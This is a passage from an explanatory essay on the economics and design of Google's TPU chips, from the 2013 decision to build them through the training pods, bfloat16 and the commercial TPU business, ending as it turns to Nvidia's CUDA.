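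The formula leaves out some risks, such as the chip failing or researchers turning to networks that it runs badly. If the chip had an even chance of working and stayed useful for only one year, the threshold against CPUs would rise from 3.7% to 22%. The formula also treats demand as all or nothing, when Google might well have got half of it. That would have been enough, since the chip would still have saved $1.35 billion.

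The same figures help explain why Google hurried. Once the demand arrived, each month without the chip would cost Google $75 million in lost savings, so two months of delay would cost more than the whole design. It therefore made sense to give up the faster memory and the power-saving circuits to start earlier.

### A published rule for building ASICs

Khazraee and colleagues restate a "two-for-two rule" that Magaki and others in their group had proposed for data-centre ASICs. Under the rule, a company at least breaks even if the computation costs more than twice as much as designing the chip and the chip at least halves the total cost of each operation. In their example, YouTube spends $30 million a year on converting videos and could design a chip for $10 million, so it passes the first test with a ratio of three to one.

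The rule is a special case of the formula above. If the yearly cost is exactly twice the design cost and k is 2, the company saves half of 2N in the first year. That equals the design cost, N, so the company gets its money back within a year if the demand is certain. It is reasonable to treat demand for video conversion as certain because YouTube already does it every day, but the speech traffic in Dean's scenario did not exist yet.

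One way to adapt the rule is to multiply the cost of the computation by the probability, p, that anybody will need it. With the illustrative figures, p times $1 billion would have to exceed $200 million, so p would have to exceed 20%. The formula gives a threshold of 3.7% because it counts three years of savings instead of one, and assumes a saving of 90% instead of 50%.

Even a cautious executive could therefore have approved the chip while thinking Dean's scenario was unlikely. At a one-in-ten chance, the expected saving was $270 million, against an outlay of $100 million. *Domain-Specific Architectures* calls the decision "a leap of faith", because management had to trust in 2013 that the neural networks of 2015 and later would justify the investment. But the financial risk was fairly small, because Google could easily afford the outlay.

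The approval is therefore weak evidence that Google's executives were confident about demand. Neither the approval nor the projection is evidence that they expected larger networks to work better.

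## What did the first TPU do, and did demand match the plan?

The first TPU multiplied matrices of 8-bit whole numbers very fast and did little else. It had a central grid of 65,536 multipliers (256 by 256), each of which could also add its product to a running sum. Google could fit so many on one chip because small whole numbers need only simple circuits. According to Jouppi and colleagues, multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes about a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the results are usually accurate enough for inference. The TPU had 25 times as many multipliers as one of the two chips on Nvidia's K80 card, the GPU in Google's comparison.

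### How the grid worked

Before a calculation, the TPU loaded one weight into each multiplier in its grid and left it there. Each clock cycle, the inputs, which entered from the left, moved one column to the right, and the running sums moved down one row. A grid that passes numbers along in regular waves like this is called a systolic array.

Take Sato and Young's small layer again, with its inputs 1, 2 and 3. A grid of three rows and two columns would hold the first unit's weights (0.5, −1 and 1) in the left column and the second unit's (1, 0 and −1) in the right. (The real chip would work with scaled whole numbers instead of 0.5.)

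- Tick 1: the input 1 meets the weight 0.5 at the top of the left column, which gives 0.5.
- Tick 2: the input 2 meets −1 in the left column, and the sum there becomes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. The input 1 has moved to the top of the right column, where it meets the weight 1 and gives 1.
- Tick 3: the input 3 meets 1 in the left column, which finishes the first unit's sum: −1.5 + 3 = 1.5. In the right column, the input 2 meets 0, and the sum stays at 1.
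- Tick 4: the input 3 meets −1 in the right column, which finishes the second unit's sum: 1 − 3 = −2.

The next request's inputs can follow one tick behind, so a long queue of requests keeps nearly every multiplier busy at every tick. The grid also saves energy because the chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in a whole row of multipliers.

Each multiplier performs two operations per tick, a multiplication and an addition, and the clock ticks 700 million times a second. The chip's top speed was therefore

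65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 92 trillion operations a second.

The weights came from an 8-gigabyte memory outside the chip. Loading a full set into the grid took 256 ticks, but the grid had room for a second set, so the TPU could load one while using the other. Another circuit applied the simple function at the end of each layer, and a 24-megabyte memory on the chip kept the results as inputs for the next layer. Most networks could run from start to finish without sending anything back to the server in between.

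The TPU's designers left out features that CPUs use to speed up typical work, such as caches and speculation. A cache is a small memory that holds copies of recently used data, and speculation means starting on instructions before knowing whether they will be needed. These methods help on average, but a wrong guess makes the work take longer. Without them, the TPU took almost the same time on every run of the same calculation, which suits a service whose slowest answers matter more than its average ones.

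### The 2017 measurements

Jouppi and colleagues tested six networks that made up 95% of the TPUs' work in July 2016. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, as in Google's 2012 speech network. Two were LSTMs, which process a sequence, such as a sentence, step by step and carry information forward. The last two were convolutional networks (CNNs). The team compared one TPU chip with one K80 chip and one 18-core Intel Haswell server CPU.

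| Network | Weights | K80 speed, CPU = 1 | TPU speed, CPU = 1 | TPU speed, K80 = 1 | TPU operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 20 million | 2.5 | 41.0 | 16.7 | 12.3 trillion |
| MLP1 | 5 million | 0.3 | 18.5 | 60.0 | 9.7 trillion |
| LSTM0 | 52 million | 0.4 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 3.7 trillion |
| LSTM1 | 34 million | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 trillion |
| CNN0 | 8 million | 1.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 | 86.0 trillion |
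| CNN1 | 100 million | 2.7 | 71.0 | 26.3 | 14.1 trillion |
| Geometric mean | | 1.1 | 14.5 | 13.2 | |
| Mean weighted by use | | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 | |

The TPU was on average 29.2 times as fast as the CPU and 15.3 times as fast as the GPU, with each network weighted by its use. The speedup varied widely, and on LSTM1 the TPU was no faster than the GPU. MLP0 alone must have occupied more than half of Google's TPUs for the weighted average speedup over the CPU to be near 30.

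The result for MLP0 depended heavily on a time limit. Its developers required 99% of requests to get an answer within 7 milliseconds. Larger batches let a processor fetch each weight less often, but they make users wait longer. Within the limit, the GPU could take only 16 requests at a time and handled 13,461 a second, 37% of its best rate. The TPU could take 200 at a time and handled 225,000 a second, 80% of its best rate. Without the limit, the TPU's lead over the GPU fell from 16.7 times to 7.7 times. The GPU reached its best rate with a response time of 8.3 milliseconds, so a limit 1.3 milliseconds longer would have cut the TPU's lead by more than half.

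Google's comparison with the CPU also favors the TPU. The critique in IEEE Spectrum's *Google Details Tensor Chip Powers* (2017) is that Google compared an 8-bit chip with processors doing more precise arithmetic than inference needs. The K80 didn't support 8-bit arithmetic, but the Intel CPU did. Jouppi and colleagues wrote 8-bit CPU code for only one of the six networks, and it ran about 3.5 times as fast as the floating-point version. If all six had gained as much, the TPU's average speed advantage over the CPU would have been about eightfold instead of 29-fold. Google's speech engineers had already shown in 2011 that such code was practical.

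The paper measures work per watt, Google's stand-in for cost, both with and without the power used by the host, the ordinary server that contains the accelerators. A host with two CPUs needed up to 504 watts, and with four TPUs added it needed 861. The "total" measure divides the work by all 861 watts, while the "incremental" measure subtracts the host's 504 first and divides by 357. Using the weighted speeds, four TPUs do 4 × 29.2 = 116.8 units of work, compared with 2 for the host's own CPUs. Per watt, that is about 34 times as much by the total measure and about 83 times by the incremental one. The lower end of each range below uses the geometric mean instead.

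| Work per watt | Total | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| GPU server against CPU server | 1.2–2.1 times | 1.7–2.9 times |
| TPU server against CPU server | 17–34 times | 41–83 times |
| TPU server against GPU server | 14–16 times | 25–29 times |

Google justified its chip internally with the incremental measure. The total measure seems fairer, because the TPU couldn't work without a host and kept it busy. The host drew 69% of its full power when its TPUs were fully loaded on CNN0. By either measure, the chip met Google's target of a tenfold improvement over GPUs, if power is a good stand-in for cost.

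### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia replied within a week. *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison* (Tyson, 2017) reports a blog post in which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, pointed out that the K80 belonged to Kepler, a generation of GPUs designed in 2009 without deep learning in mind. Nvidia's P40, two generations newer, ran inference 26 times as fast as the K80. Google's figure for the TPU was 13 times the K80's speed, so the P40 appeared to be twice as fast as the TPU.

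However, the two figures come from different networks. Nvidia tested the P40 on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network for images, according to The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* Google's 13 is the geometric mean for all six of its networks. On its two convolutional networks, one of which derived from a successor to GoogLeNet, the TPU was 25 and 26 times as fast as the K80. On similar networks, the P40 would therefore be about level with the TPU. The Next Platform also translated Nvidia's claim into 560,000 inferences a second for the P40 and 280,000 for the TPU, but the TPU reached 280,000 on the small MLP0 and only 4,700 on CNN1.

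The P40 also used far more power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU* lists a maximum of 250 watts for the P40 and 75 for the TPU. If the P40 really was twice as fast, it did about 60% as much work per watt as the TPU. If the two were equally fast, it did 30% as much. Tom's Hardware suggests that the P40 beat the K80 by so much mainly because it supported 8-bit arithmetic, a shortcut Google had also used in the TPU.

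Google's engineers answered in 2018 in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*. They argued first that Google has so many servers that, for reliability, it needs chips that detect errors in their own memory. They ruled out the P40 because it does not check its internal memory. BINUS University's *NVIDIA Tesla P40* does list error protection, but this presumably covers the larger memory on the card outside the chip.

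The other argument was about dates. Nvidia announced the K80 in November 2014, six months before Google deployed the TPU, and NVIDIA (2016) planned to release the P40 in October 2016, well over a year after that deployment. The engineers added that customers often wait a long time between a GPU's announcement and its use in data centres:

| GPU | Announced | Available from Amazon | Available from Microsoft |
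|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | November 2014 | 22 months later | 25 months later |
| M60 | August 2015 | 23 months later | not listed |
| P100 | April 2016 | not listed | 13 months later |
| V100 | May 2017 | 5 months later | 7 months later |

These delays probably exaggerate how long Google would have waited, since Jouppi and colleagues treat the K80 as a machine Google could deploy in 2015, while Amazon did not offer it until September 2016. Still, nobody could have bought a P40 in 2015, much less in 2013. The K80 is therefore the right comparison for judging Google's original decision, and the P40 for judging whether Google should have designed another chip. Nvidia had a reasonable argument about the second decision, because on image networks a GPU that could also train models had roughly matched the TPU's speed in under two years, though it used more than three times the power.

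### Built for many networks, but not for much larger ones

In 2013, Google's chip designers were preparing to run finished networks for users. The first TPU could not train networks because it had no floating-point arithmetic, which engineers almost always used for the very small weight changes made in training.

Jouppi and colleagues write that the chip had to be flexible enough for the networks of 2015 and later, as well as those of 2013. The design met this requirement. Google's speech network of 2012 had five layers of weights, and by 2016 TPUs were running LSTMs with more than 50 layers and a convolutional network with 89. Jouppi told The Next Platform that the chip could run all of these because its basic instruction was matrix multiplication, which they all need.

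The design made much less allowance for networks that grew in size. At one byte per weight, the 8-gigabyte memory could hold about 86 networks as large as CNN1, the largest of the six, but Jouppi and colleagues explain this capacity as room for many networks at once. The chip could read only 34 billion weights a second from that memory, or about 240 million in 7 milliseconds. A network more than about 2.4 times the size of CNN1 would therefore miss the time limit even if the chip only fetched each weight once and did nothing else. Google could have divided a larger network among several chips or accepted slower answers. But designers who expected services to run networks ten times as large within a few years would have had a strong reason to choose faster memory, even if that meant some delay.

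The grid was also about as large as the networks of the time could use. When Jouppi and colleagues simulated a grid with 512 multipliers on each side, the average speed fell slightly. LSTM1, for example, uses matrices of 600 by 600 weights. The TPU covers such a matrix in nine loads of its grid, which take a total of 18 microseconds. The larger grid would need only four loads, but many multipliers would be idle and each load would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

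Google's planners may still have believed in larger networks. They were in a hurry and could expect to replace the chip after about three years, so they may have left larger networks to a later chip.

### Response times and memory

The planners misjudged how developers would use the chip. In 2014 some people at Google thought that services would batch enough requests to run the TPU at full speed, or could tolerate slower answers. One of the main applications they had in mind was image processing that no user was waiting for. But many interactive services wanted TPUs, and their developers often preferred quick answers to large batches. LSTM1's developers had already asked for a response time of 10 milliseconds in 2014, and they tightened this to 7 when they moved their network to the TPU.

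Smaller batches made the slow memory a serious problem. At full speed, the grid performs 46 trillion multiplications a second, but the memory supplies only 34 billion weights a second. The chip therefore has to use each weight about 1,350 times before replacing it to keep all the multipliers in use. In an MLP, each request uses each weight once, so full speed requires a batch of about 1,350 requests.

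The designers had sized the on-chip memory for MLP batches of up to 2,048, which would have been enough for full speed, but in practice MLP0 ran in batches of 200. That is 15% of the 1,350 needed for full speed, which implies about 14 trillion operations a second, close to the 12.3 trillion that Google measured. The LSTMs used batches of 64 and 96 and did even worse. Memory speed limited four of the six networks, all of them MLPs or LSTMs, and these two types occupied 90% of the TPUs. CNN0 came close to full speed because a convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions in each image.

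The chip still succeeded because its multipliers took up little area and used little energy. Even at 13% of its top speed on MLP0, it was much faster than the CPU and the GPU. The planners had misjudged the conditions in which it would be used, but the tenfold target left enough margin for the error.

### Ten times as many chips

The plan was most wrong about the number of chips. Andy Swing, an engineer on Google's machine-learning hardware, told Gartenberg that the team thought it would "maybe build under 10,000" of the first TPU and ended up building more than 100,000. Swing was speaking about a decade later, in an article that promotes Google's chips, and he did not say when the team made its estimate. But a slightly faulty memory would not explain a tenfold error.

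The extra volume also lowered the design cost per chip. If the design cost $50 million to $100 million, that would have been $5,000 to $10,000 for each of the planned 10,000 chips, more than the roughly $4,700 that The Next Platform estimated for an entire P40. Spread over 100,000 chips, it would be only $500 to $1,000 each. Ian Buck, who ran Nvidia's data-centre business, told The Next Platform that a given amount of performance should cost "far less" on a GPU than on a TPU. That might have been true for the planned 10,000 chips, but it is harder to believe at the volume Google reached.

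In Dean's speech scenario, one TPU could have handled about 1,070 speakers at once, if its speed falls in proportion to the number of weights. The TPU ran MLP0, which has 20 million weights, 225,000 times a second within the time limit. At that rate, it could run the 2012 speech network, which had 42 million weights, about 107,000 times a second. The speech network processed 100 frames a second for each speaker.

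With the same allowances for busy hours and spare capacity as before, 100 million users would need capacity for 1.25 million speakers at once, or about 1,170 TPUs. The table repeats the calculation for more users and for two other speeds. The lowest speed is LSTM1's, which would apply if Google moved speech recognition to that type of network. The highest is the chip's top speed, which planners might have used if they expected large batches.

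| Users | TPUs at top speed | TPUs at MLP0's speed | TPUs at LSTM1's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 110 | 1,170 | 3,750 |
| 300 million | 340 | 3,500 | 11,250 |
| 1 billion | 1,140 | 11,700 | 37,500 |
| 2 billion | 2,300 | 23,300 | 75,000 |

On the earlier assumptions, speech would have doubled Google's fleet at between 440 million and 1.3 billion users, depending on the software. At MLP0's speed, that load would have required about 5,100 to 15,200 TPUs, so the planned total of just under 10,000 was about what Google would have needed for speech alone. But the match may be a coincidence, because planners who assumed the chip's top speed would have expected to need fewer than 1,500 for the same users, leaving most of the 10,000 for other services.

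The calculation covers only the neural network, and CPUs would still have had to search for the words. With the fast code of 2011, that search may have taken more processor time than the network. TPUs would have removed most of the load if Dean assumed the slower floating-point software, but perhaps less than half of it otherwise.

Speech is unlikely to account for 100,000 chips. Even if 2 billion people talked to their phones for three minutes a day, speech recognition would need fewer than a quarter of those chips at MLP0's speed, and there is no sign that people ever talked to them that much. Swing's list of TPU users includes advertising, search, speech, self-driving cars and AlphaGo, which played the board game Go. In July 2016, MLPs occupied 61% of the TPUs, LSTMs 29% and convolutional networks 5%. Jouppi and colleagues identify four of the six networks. One MLP was RankBrain, which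 helps to order search results, and one LSTM was part of Google's translation system. The convolutional networks were AlphaGo and Inception, which recognises images. Speech may have been one of the other two, but the paper does not give its share.

Google needed ten times as many chips as it had planned, mostly because so many of its services used networks of roughly the size it already had. Four of the six networks had fewer weights than the speech network of 2012, and MLP0, the most heavily used, had half as many. The number of weights is an imperfect guide to the computing required, because a convolutional network does far more arithmetic with each weight, and the whole translation system was larger than the part in the test. But convolutional networks occupied only one TPU in twenty.

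## Why did Google start building machines for training?

In late 2014, while the first TPU was still being manufactured, its designers turned to the slow training that was delaying new networks, a problem the chip couldn't solve. Google responded by building a second chip and a supercomputer with 256 copies of it.

### What training asks of a machine

Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs the network forward on an example, as in inference, and compares the output with the correct answer. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. The forward run is less than a third of the computation.

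The first unit of the small layer used earlier has inputs 1, 2 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and an output of 1.5. If the correct output is 1, the error is 0.5. Multiplying the error by each input gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The program multiplies these by a small number called the learning rate, for example 0.001, and subtracts the results from the weights, which become 0.4995, −1.001 and 0.9985. The output falls to 1.493, slightly closer to 1. Training repeats this step millions of times with different examples.

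The changes are too small for the first TPU's arithmetic. An 8-bit whole number has 256 possible values. If they cover weights from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so all three changes would round to zero. The network would learn nothing, however many such steps the program took.

The program also needed the inputs again after it had calculated the error. In a deep network, each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so a machine used for training has to keep them all until the backward pass reaches them, while an inference chip can discard them almost immediately. These stored outputs can take up ten times as much memory as the weights.

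Training is also harder to spread over many chips. One user's request doesn't depend on another's, so Google can serve twice as many people with twice as many chips that never communicate. When chips train one network together, each uses different examples to calculate changes to the weights, and the chips have to combine those changes into a single set of weights. If the network has 100 million weights and each change takes four bytes, each chip has to send 400 megabytes. That takes 0.32 seconds at 10 gigabits a second, a common speed for data-centre networks at the time. If the arithmetic for each step takes a tenth of a second, the chips spend about three-quarters of their time waiting.

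Training also takes far more total arithmetic than inference. In a talk recorded in Cutress's *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (2020), the designers of Google's training chips put one inference at about a billion operations and a training run at 10¹⁸ to 10²¹, which is a billion to a trillion times as many. A service with a billion requests a day would take between one day and almost three years to do as much arithmetic as one training run.

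### From CPUs to 40,000 GPUs

Google first trained its large networks on CPUs. In one well-known experiment, its DistBelief software used 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines to learn to recognise cats and other things in YouTube images. The Register (2013) put the cost of the machines at around $1 million. It reported that other researchers had trained a network 6.5 times as large in three days on 16 servers containing 64 Nvidia graphics cards, and it gave the price of that system as about $20,000. That price must be for a smaller version, since 64 of those cards would cost $32,000 at their launch price of about $500 each. But even at several times $20,000, the GPU system would have been much cheaper than Google's.

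Google was slow to adopt GPUs for deep learning. When Alex Krizhevsky, who had built AlexNet, joined the company in 2013, he found its networks running on CPUs. He bought a GPU machine from a local electronics store, put it in a closet near his desk and trained his networks on it. *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* quotes this story from *Genius Makers*, a history of deep learning by the journalist Cade Metz.

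The same history of the chip reports that in 2014 Google decided to buy 40,000 Nvidia GPUs for about $130 million. According to an article on 3M's website, which gives the same numbers, the request came in the spring and management balked at first. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, reportedly approved the order himself. The two accounts probably aren't independent, because both appear to draw on Metz's book. Google does not seem to have confirmed the numbers, but they imply a price of about $3,250 per GPU, which is plausible for a large order of server-grade cards.

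If the numbers are right, this one order cost more than $100 million, the high estimate given earlier for designing the first TPU. It was also less risky, because the GPUs could train almost any network Google's researchers devised.

### Why a supercomputer?

According to Gartenberg, Jouppi recalled the team realising in late 2014 that "training capability was the limiting factor to producing models". This shortage is odd, because Google had ordered 40,000 GPUs only months earlier. Some of them may not have been installed yet, and researchers tend to try more ideas when they have more computing power. Google's engineers have also described training in 2014 as taking place on clusters of CPUs, whereas Jouppi mentions both CPUs and GPUs, so the change to GPUs was probably still under way.

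*Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) describes producing a neural network as a pipeline from data to training to serving, its word for inference. The first TPU had improved only serving. Jouppi recalled that many people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build, but the team planned an entire supercomputer.

Google started building machines for training mainly because training took too long. Its production networks would have taken between two and 16 months to train on one second-generation chip. If 256 chips shared the work perfectly, two months would become about six hours and 16 months would become two days. The team could not have known these figures in 2014, since the chip did not exist, but Google's speech researchers had already faced a training schedule of about 80 days on one GPU.

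The GPU order suggests that total computing power was only part of the shortage. A server GPU of 2014 could do at most about 4 trillion floating-point operations a second, so 40,000 of them had a combined top speed of about 160 petaflops (160,000 trillion operations a second), about 14 times that of the supercomputer Google eventually built. But if the GPUs communicated over an ordinary data-centre network, as most probably did, Google could not easily have used hundreds of them on one job.

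The plan was ambitious, but Google restricted both the number of engineers and the budget, according to The Next Platform's *What Chip Startups Can Learn from Google's TPU Design Team*. To save time, the team tried to invent as little as possible. Jouppi's slides compare the chip to the Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer whose designers had added operations on whole lists of numbers to an earlier type of machine. Google's engineers started from a processor that already had such operations and added matrix multiplication. They connected the chips with a simpler version of the network in the Cray T3D, a supercomputer from about 1993. The new machine still took more than two years, compared with 15 months for the first TPU.

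### Half the bits, the full range

The second TPU had to multiply floating-point numbers, which computers store as a fraction and an exponent. The number of bits in the fraction determines a number's precision, and the number in the exponent determines its range, meaning how large or small it can be. Training programs generally used 32 bits per number. Using 16 would halve the memory needed, but the standard 16-bit format, FP16, has a narrow range. For example, it rounds 0.00000001 to zero, and training produces many numbers that small.

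Google's software already saved space in another way, by storing only the first 16 bits of 32-bit numbers. This keeps the whole exponent but loses precision. The engineers built this format, called bfloat16 (short for "brain floating point"), into the chip's multipliers.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Smallest number at full precision | Largest number | Approximate multiplier size, bfloat16 = 1 |
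|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 10⁻³⁸ | 3 × 10³⁸ | 9 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 | 1.9 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 10⁻³⁸ | 3 × 10³⁸ | 1 |

The last column uses the rule of thumb that a multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of fraction bits, counting one implicit bit. This gives 11² = 121 for FP16 and 8² = 64 for bfloat16. A bfloat16 multiplier is therefore about half the size of an FP16 one, although bfloat16 covers a far wider range.

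Low precision still causes trouble when a program adds a small number to a large one. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. The chip therefore multiplied in bfloat16 but added the products, and did nearly everything else, in 32 bits. Researchers using FP16 can avoid losing small changes by multiplying the errors by a large constant and dividing it out later, but they have to choose the constant and check that it works. With bfloat16, Google's programmers could move a network between CPUs, GPUs and TPUs and get the same results, according to Jouppi.

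### Pods of 256 chips

Google mounted the chips in groups of four and connected 64 of these groups into a "pod" with a top speed of 11.5 petaflops. Each chip could do about 45 trillion floating-point operations a second, half as many as the first TPU did in 8-bit arithmetic.

The chips formed a grid of 16 rows and 16 columns. Each was linked directly to its four neighbours, and the chips at the end of each row and column were linked back to those at the start, an arrangement called a torus. Each link carried 496 gigabits a second in each direction, about 50 times the speed of the ordinary network in the earlier example. The 400 megabytes of changes would cross one link in 6.5 milliseconds instead of 320, so the chips would wait about 6% of the time instead of 76%.

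Fast links also changed how training worked. In DistBelief, each machine sent its changes to central servers as soon as it finished, without waiting for the others, so it often worked from weights that other machines had since changed. In a pod, all the chips could combine their changes after every step and continue from identical weights. Google's internal studies suggested that this could give better results for the same amount of computing.

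The first TPU's worst bottleneck was its memory, so the engineers also switched to a type that was 20 times as fast. The new memory sat beside the chip in the same package, which allowed many more connections between the two.

Pods worked well for most of Google's networks. Google measured how much faster six production networks trained on 1,024 third-generation TPU chips. Four reached 96% to 99% of a perfect speedup. The other two, both MLPs, reached only 14% and 40% because they relied on large look-up tables that were hard to divide among the chips.

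### Designing for unknown networks

The team had to choose the chip's circuits years before researchers would use them. "We didn't know what models would look like in 2–8 years," Jouppi told Gartenberg, but the engineers were sure the models would depend on the same kind of mathematics. They gave up the last 10% to 20% of possible efficiency so that a change in research trends would not make the chip obsolete within a year.

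Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely researchers are to change their methods. Suppose a fully specialised chip does one unit of work a year for three years, but becomes useless if methods change after the first year. If the probability of that change is p, the chip's expected output is 3 − 2p units. A flexible chip that does 20% less work a year produces 2.4 units either way, so it is the better choice if p is above 30%. If it does only 10% less, the threshold is 15%.

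Early in 2015, while Google was designing its training chip, researchers published batch normalisation, a method that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. It made some networks train up to 14 times as fast. The team decided the chip had to support it, so they enlarged the part that handles lists of numbers and added an operation for inverse square roots. They also replaced the first TPU's grid of 256 by 256 multipliers with grids of 128 by 128. In simulations of convolutional networks, four of the smaller grids kept 37% to 48% of their multipliers busy, compared with 22% to 30% for one large grid of about the same total area.

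A bigger change was the transformer, a new type of network for language that Google's researchers published in 2017, the year the company put the chip into service. By April 2019, transformers were as common on Google's training TPUs as older sequence networks such as LSTMs. The chip could run transformers because they also consist largely of matrix multiplications.

### How much growth did the team expect?

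In their accounts, the designers don't say what growth rate they planned for in 2014. In 2020 they recalled that demand for training had seemed unlimited, and noted that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown tenfold a year from 2012 to 2018, though most of that growth came after the decision. Google's engineers later found that the company's production networks grew much more slowly, by about 1.5 times a year.

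Over two years of design and three of service, growth of 1.5 times a year multiplies the need by 7.6, while growth of ten times a year multiplies it by 100,000. A planner can allow for the slower growth by making a chip somewhat larger than today's networks require. No chip can leave enough room for the faster growth, so the planner has to rely on joining more chips together and replacing them often.

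Google did both. According to Jouppi's slides, the third-generation pod had ten times the performance of the second, and the fourth had ten times that of the third. This hundredfold increase took about four years. A network growing at 1.5 times a year would have become only five times as large in that time. Some of the extra capacity went to additional networks, because Google could divide a pod among several jobs. But if Google had been planning only for the typical production network, it would have had little reason to keep making the pods so much larger.

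The 2014 decision is therefore better evidence than the first TPU that Google was interested in larger models. If Google had wanted only to train many networks of the existing size, it could have given each network its own chip and left out the fast links, which took up 13% of the chip's area. The team evidently expected single training runs to need many chips at once. Swing told Gartenberg that a big focus was "to get the scale", as well as to make training affordable.

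However, existing networks could explain much of that need. An engineer whose network takes 16 months to train wants hundreds of chips even if the network never grows. If every chip holds a complete copy of the network, adding chips lets researchers train faster or on more data, but the network must still fit in one chip's memory. Each chip had 16 gigabytes, enough to train a network of about 360 million weights, assuming four bytes per weight plus ten times as much for temporary storage.

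The links also made much larger networks possible, because engineers could divide a network among the chips. By the same arithmetic, a whole pod had enough memory for about 90 billion weights, although training such a network on one pod would have been very slow. The first TPU's slow memory had not allowed comparable growth in network size.

In 2020, besides the long training times, the designers also cited the accepted wisdom among researchers that larger datasets and larger machines led to larger breakthroughs. That explanation implies that they expected demand from larger models, though not necessarily that they believed the scaling hypothesis. But they wrote it six years after the decision, when the results of larger machines were already known, so it is weaker evidence of what they believed in 2014 than the machine itself.

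### From internal tool to business

Google built its first TPUs for its own services. Zak Stone, who joined in 2016, founded a programme to rent TPUs to other companies, and a small team launched it in early 2018. By 2024 its customers included the AI company Anthropic, according to Gartenberg. Google later offered the hardware for use outside its own data centres. The Information's *Google Battles Nvidia with TPUs and OpenAI With Pretraining, Automating Wall Street* (2025) covers its attempts to interest Meta and financial institutions. Ghoshal reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026) that by July 2026 executives were describing the chips as the start of a commercial hardware business.

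Google's AI chip business had nearly 100 customers by November 2026, according to *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers as it adds TPU 8tx* (Rijo, 2026). That month, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two additions to Google's eighth generation of TPUs, for a total of four new systems in a year. The 8i Max has twice the computing power and memory speed of the earlier TPU 8i. The 8tx isolates data while the chip is working on it, a feature meant for regulated companies.

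Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, attributes this success to a strategy that Google began ten years earlier (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Google Cloud chief reveals the long game*). That fits the decision to keep designing chips, but the accounts of 2013 and 2014 mention only Google's own needs. Selling TPUs to others seems to have come later.

The designers still have to predict what researchers will want to compute. In a 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean said that they try to look two to six years ahead, slightly further than his 2019 estimates implied. The team sometimes includes a speculative feature if it takes up little of the chip and could make some future method ten times as fast. It runs careful experiments before making larger changes. Google's researchers also adapt their networks to the chips they expect to have, which makes the designers'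 predictions more likely to come true.

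## How did Nvidia come to see deep learning as its market?

When Google was estimating the cost of speech recognition, many deep-learning researchers were already training their networks on Nvidia's gaming cards. Nvidia had not planned for these customers, who came because of CUDA, a software platform it launched in 2006 for scientists and engineers.

### A platform for scientists

Programmers wanted to use graphics chips for calculation before CUDA existed. BetaNews' *nVidia DirectX 10 Graphics Cards Do CPU Work* (2006) reported when CUDA launched that laboratories and hobbyists had already been experimenting with the chips for numerical and statistical work. They had to express their calculations as graphics operations, for example by storing numbers as the colours of pixels.

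CUDA let them write in C, a common programming language, instead. NVIDIA (2006) announced the first C compiler for a GPU and promised to solve some problems up to 100 times faster than traditional methods. The programmer writes instructions for one small piece of the work, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of them on different data. In a neural-network layer with 1,000 units, each copy could calculate one unit's weighted sum. A CUDA program also adjusts to the number of processors in a GPU, as NVIDIA explained in 2007, so a scientist could buy a faster card without rewriting the program.

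When it released a public test version of CUDA in February 2007, NVIDIA (2007) recommended the GPU for seismic processing in oil and gas exploration, bioscience and financial modelling. Deep learning was then an unlikely reason to build CUDA. In *Working AI*, an interview from about 2019, Bryan Catanzaro recalls that when he started his doctorate in 2005, people saw neural networks as a little old-fashioned and unlikely to solve any important problems. He later wrote the prototype of Nvidia's neural-network library.

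Nvidia had a commercial reason to look beyond graphics. Mark Stevens, a board member, says in Sequoia Capital's *Nvidia* (2023) that growth in the PC market was levelling off. The board worried that Nvidia would always compete with Intel there unless it developed a market of its own.

### What CUDA cost

The first cards that could run CUDA sold for $599 and $449, and Nvidia aimed them at keen gamers, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006). Few gamers had any use for scientific computing, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put CUDA on their cards anyway. He explained in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* (March 2026) that developers write software for machines that many people own, and Nvidia was already selling millions of gaming cards a year. If every card could run CUDA, any student with a gaming PC could try it.

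Gamers would not pay extra for CUDA. Huang recalls that it raised Nvidia's costs by 50% when the company's gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, was 35%. A card that sold for $100 would have cost $65 to make before CUDA and $97.50 with it, cutting the gross profit from $35 to $2.50. He hoped to earn the money back from workstations and supercomputers, whose buyers might pay more.

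These numbers are a recollection from almost 20 years later, and they can hardly have applied to the whole company for long, because Nvidia would have had almost nothing left to pay its engineers. They may describe certain chips or the worst period. Huang also says that Nvidia's market value fell from roughly $6–8 billion to about $1.5 billion after the launch, but the 2008 financial crisis must account for some of that fall. Even if the true cost was much lower, CUDA was an expensive commitment, and Nvidia made it for reasons unrelated to AI.

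### Neural networks on gaming cards

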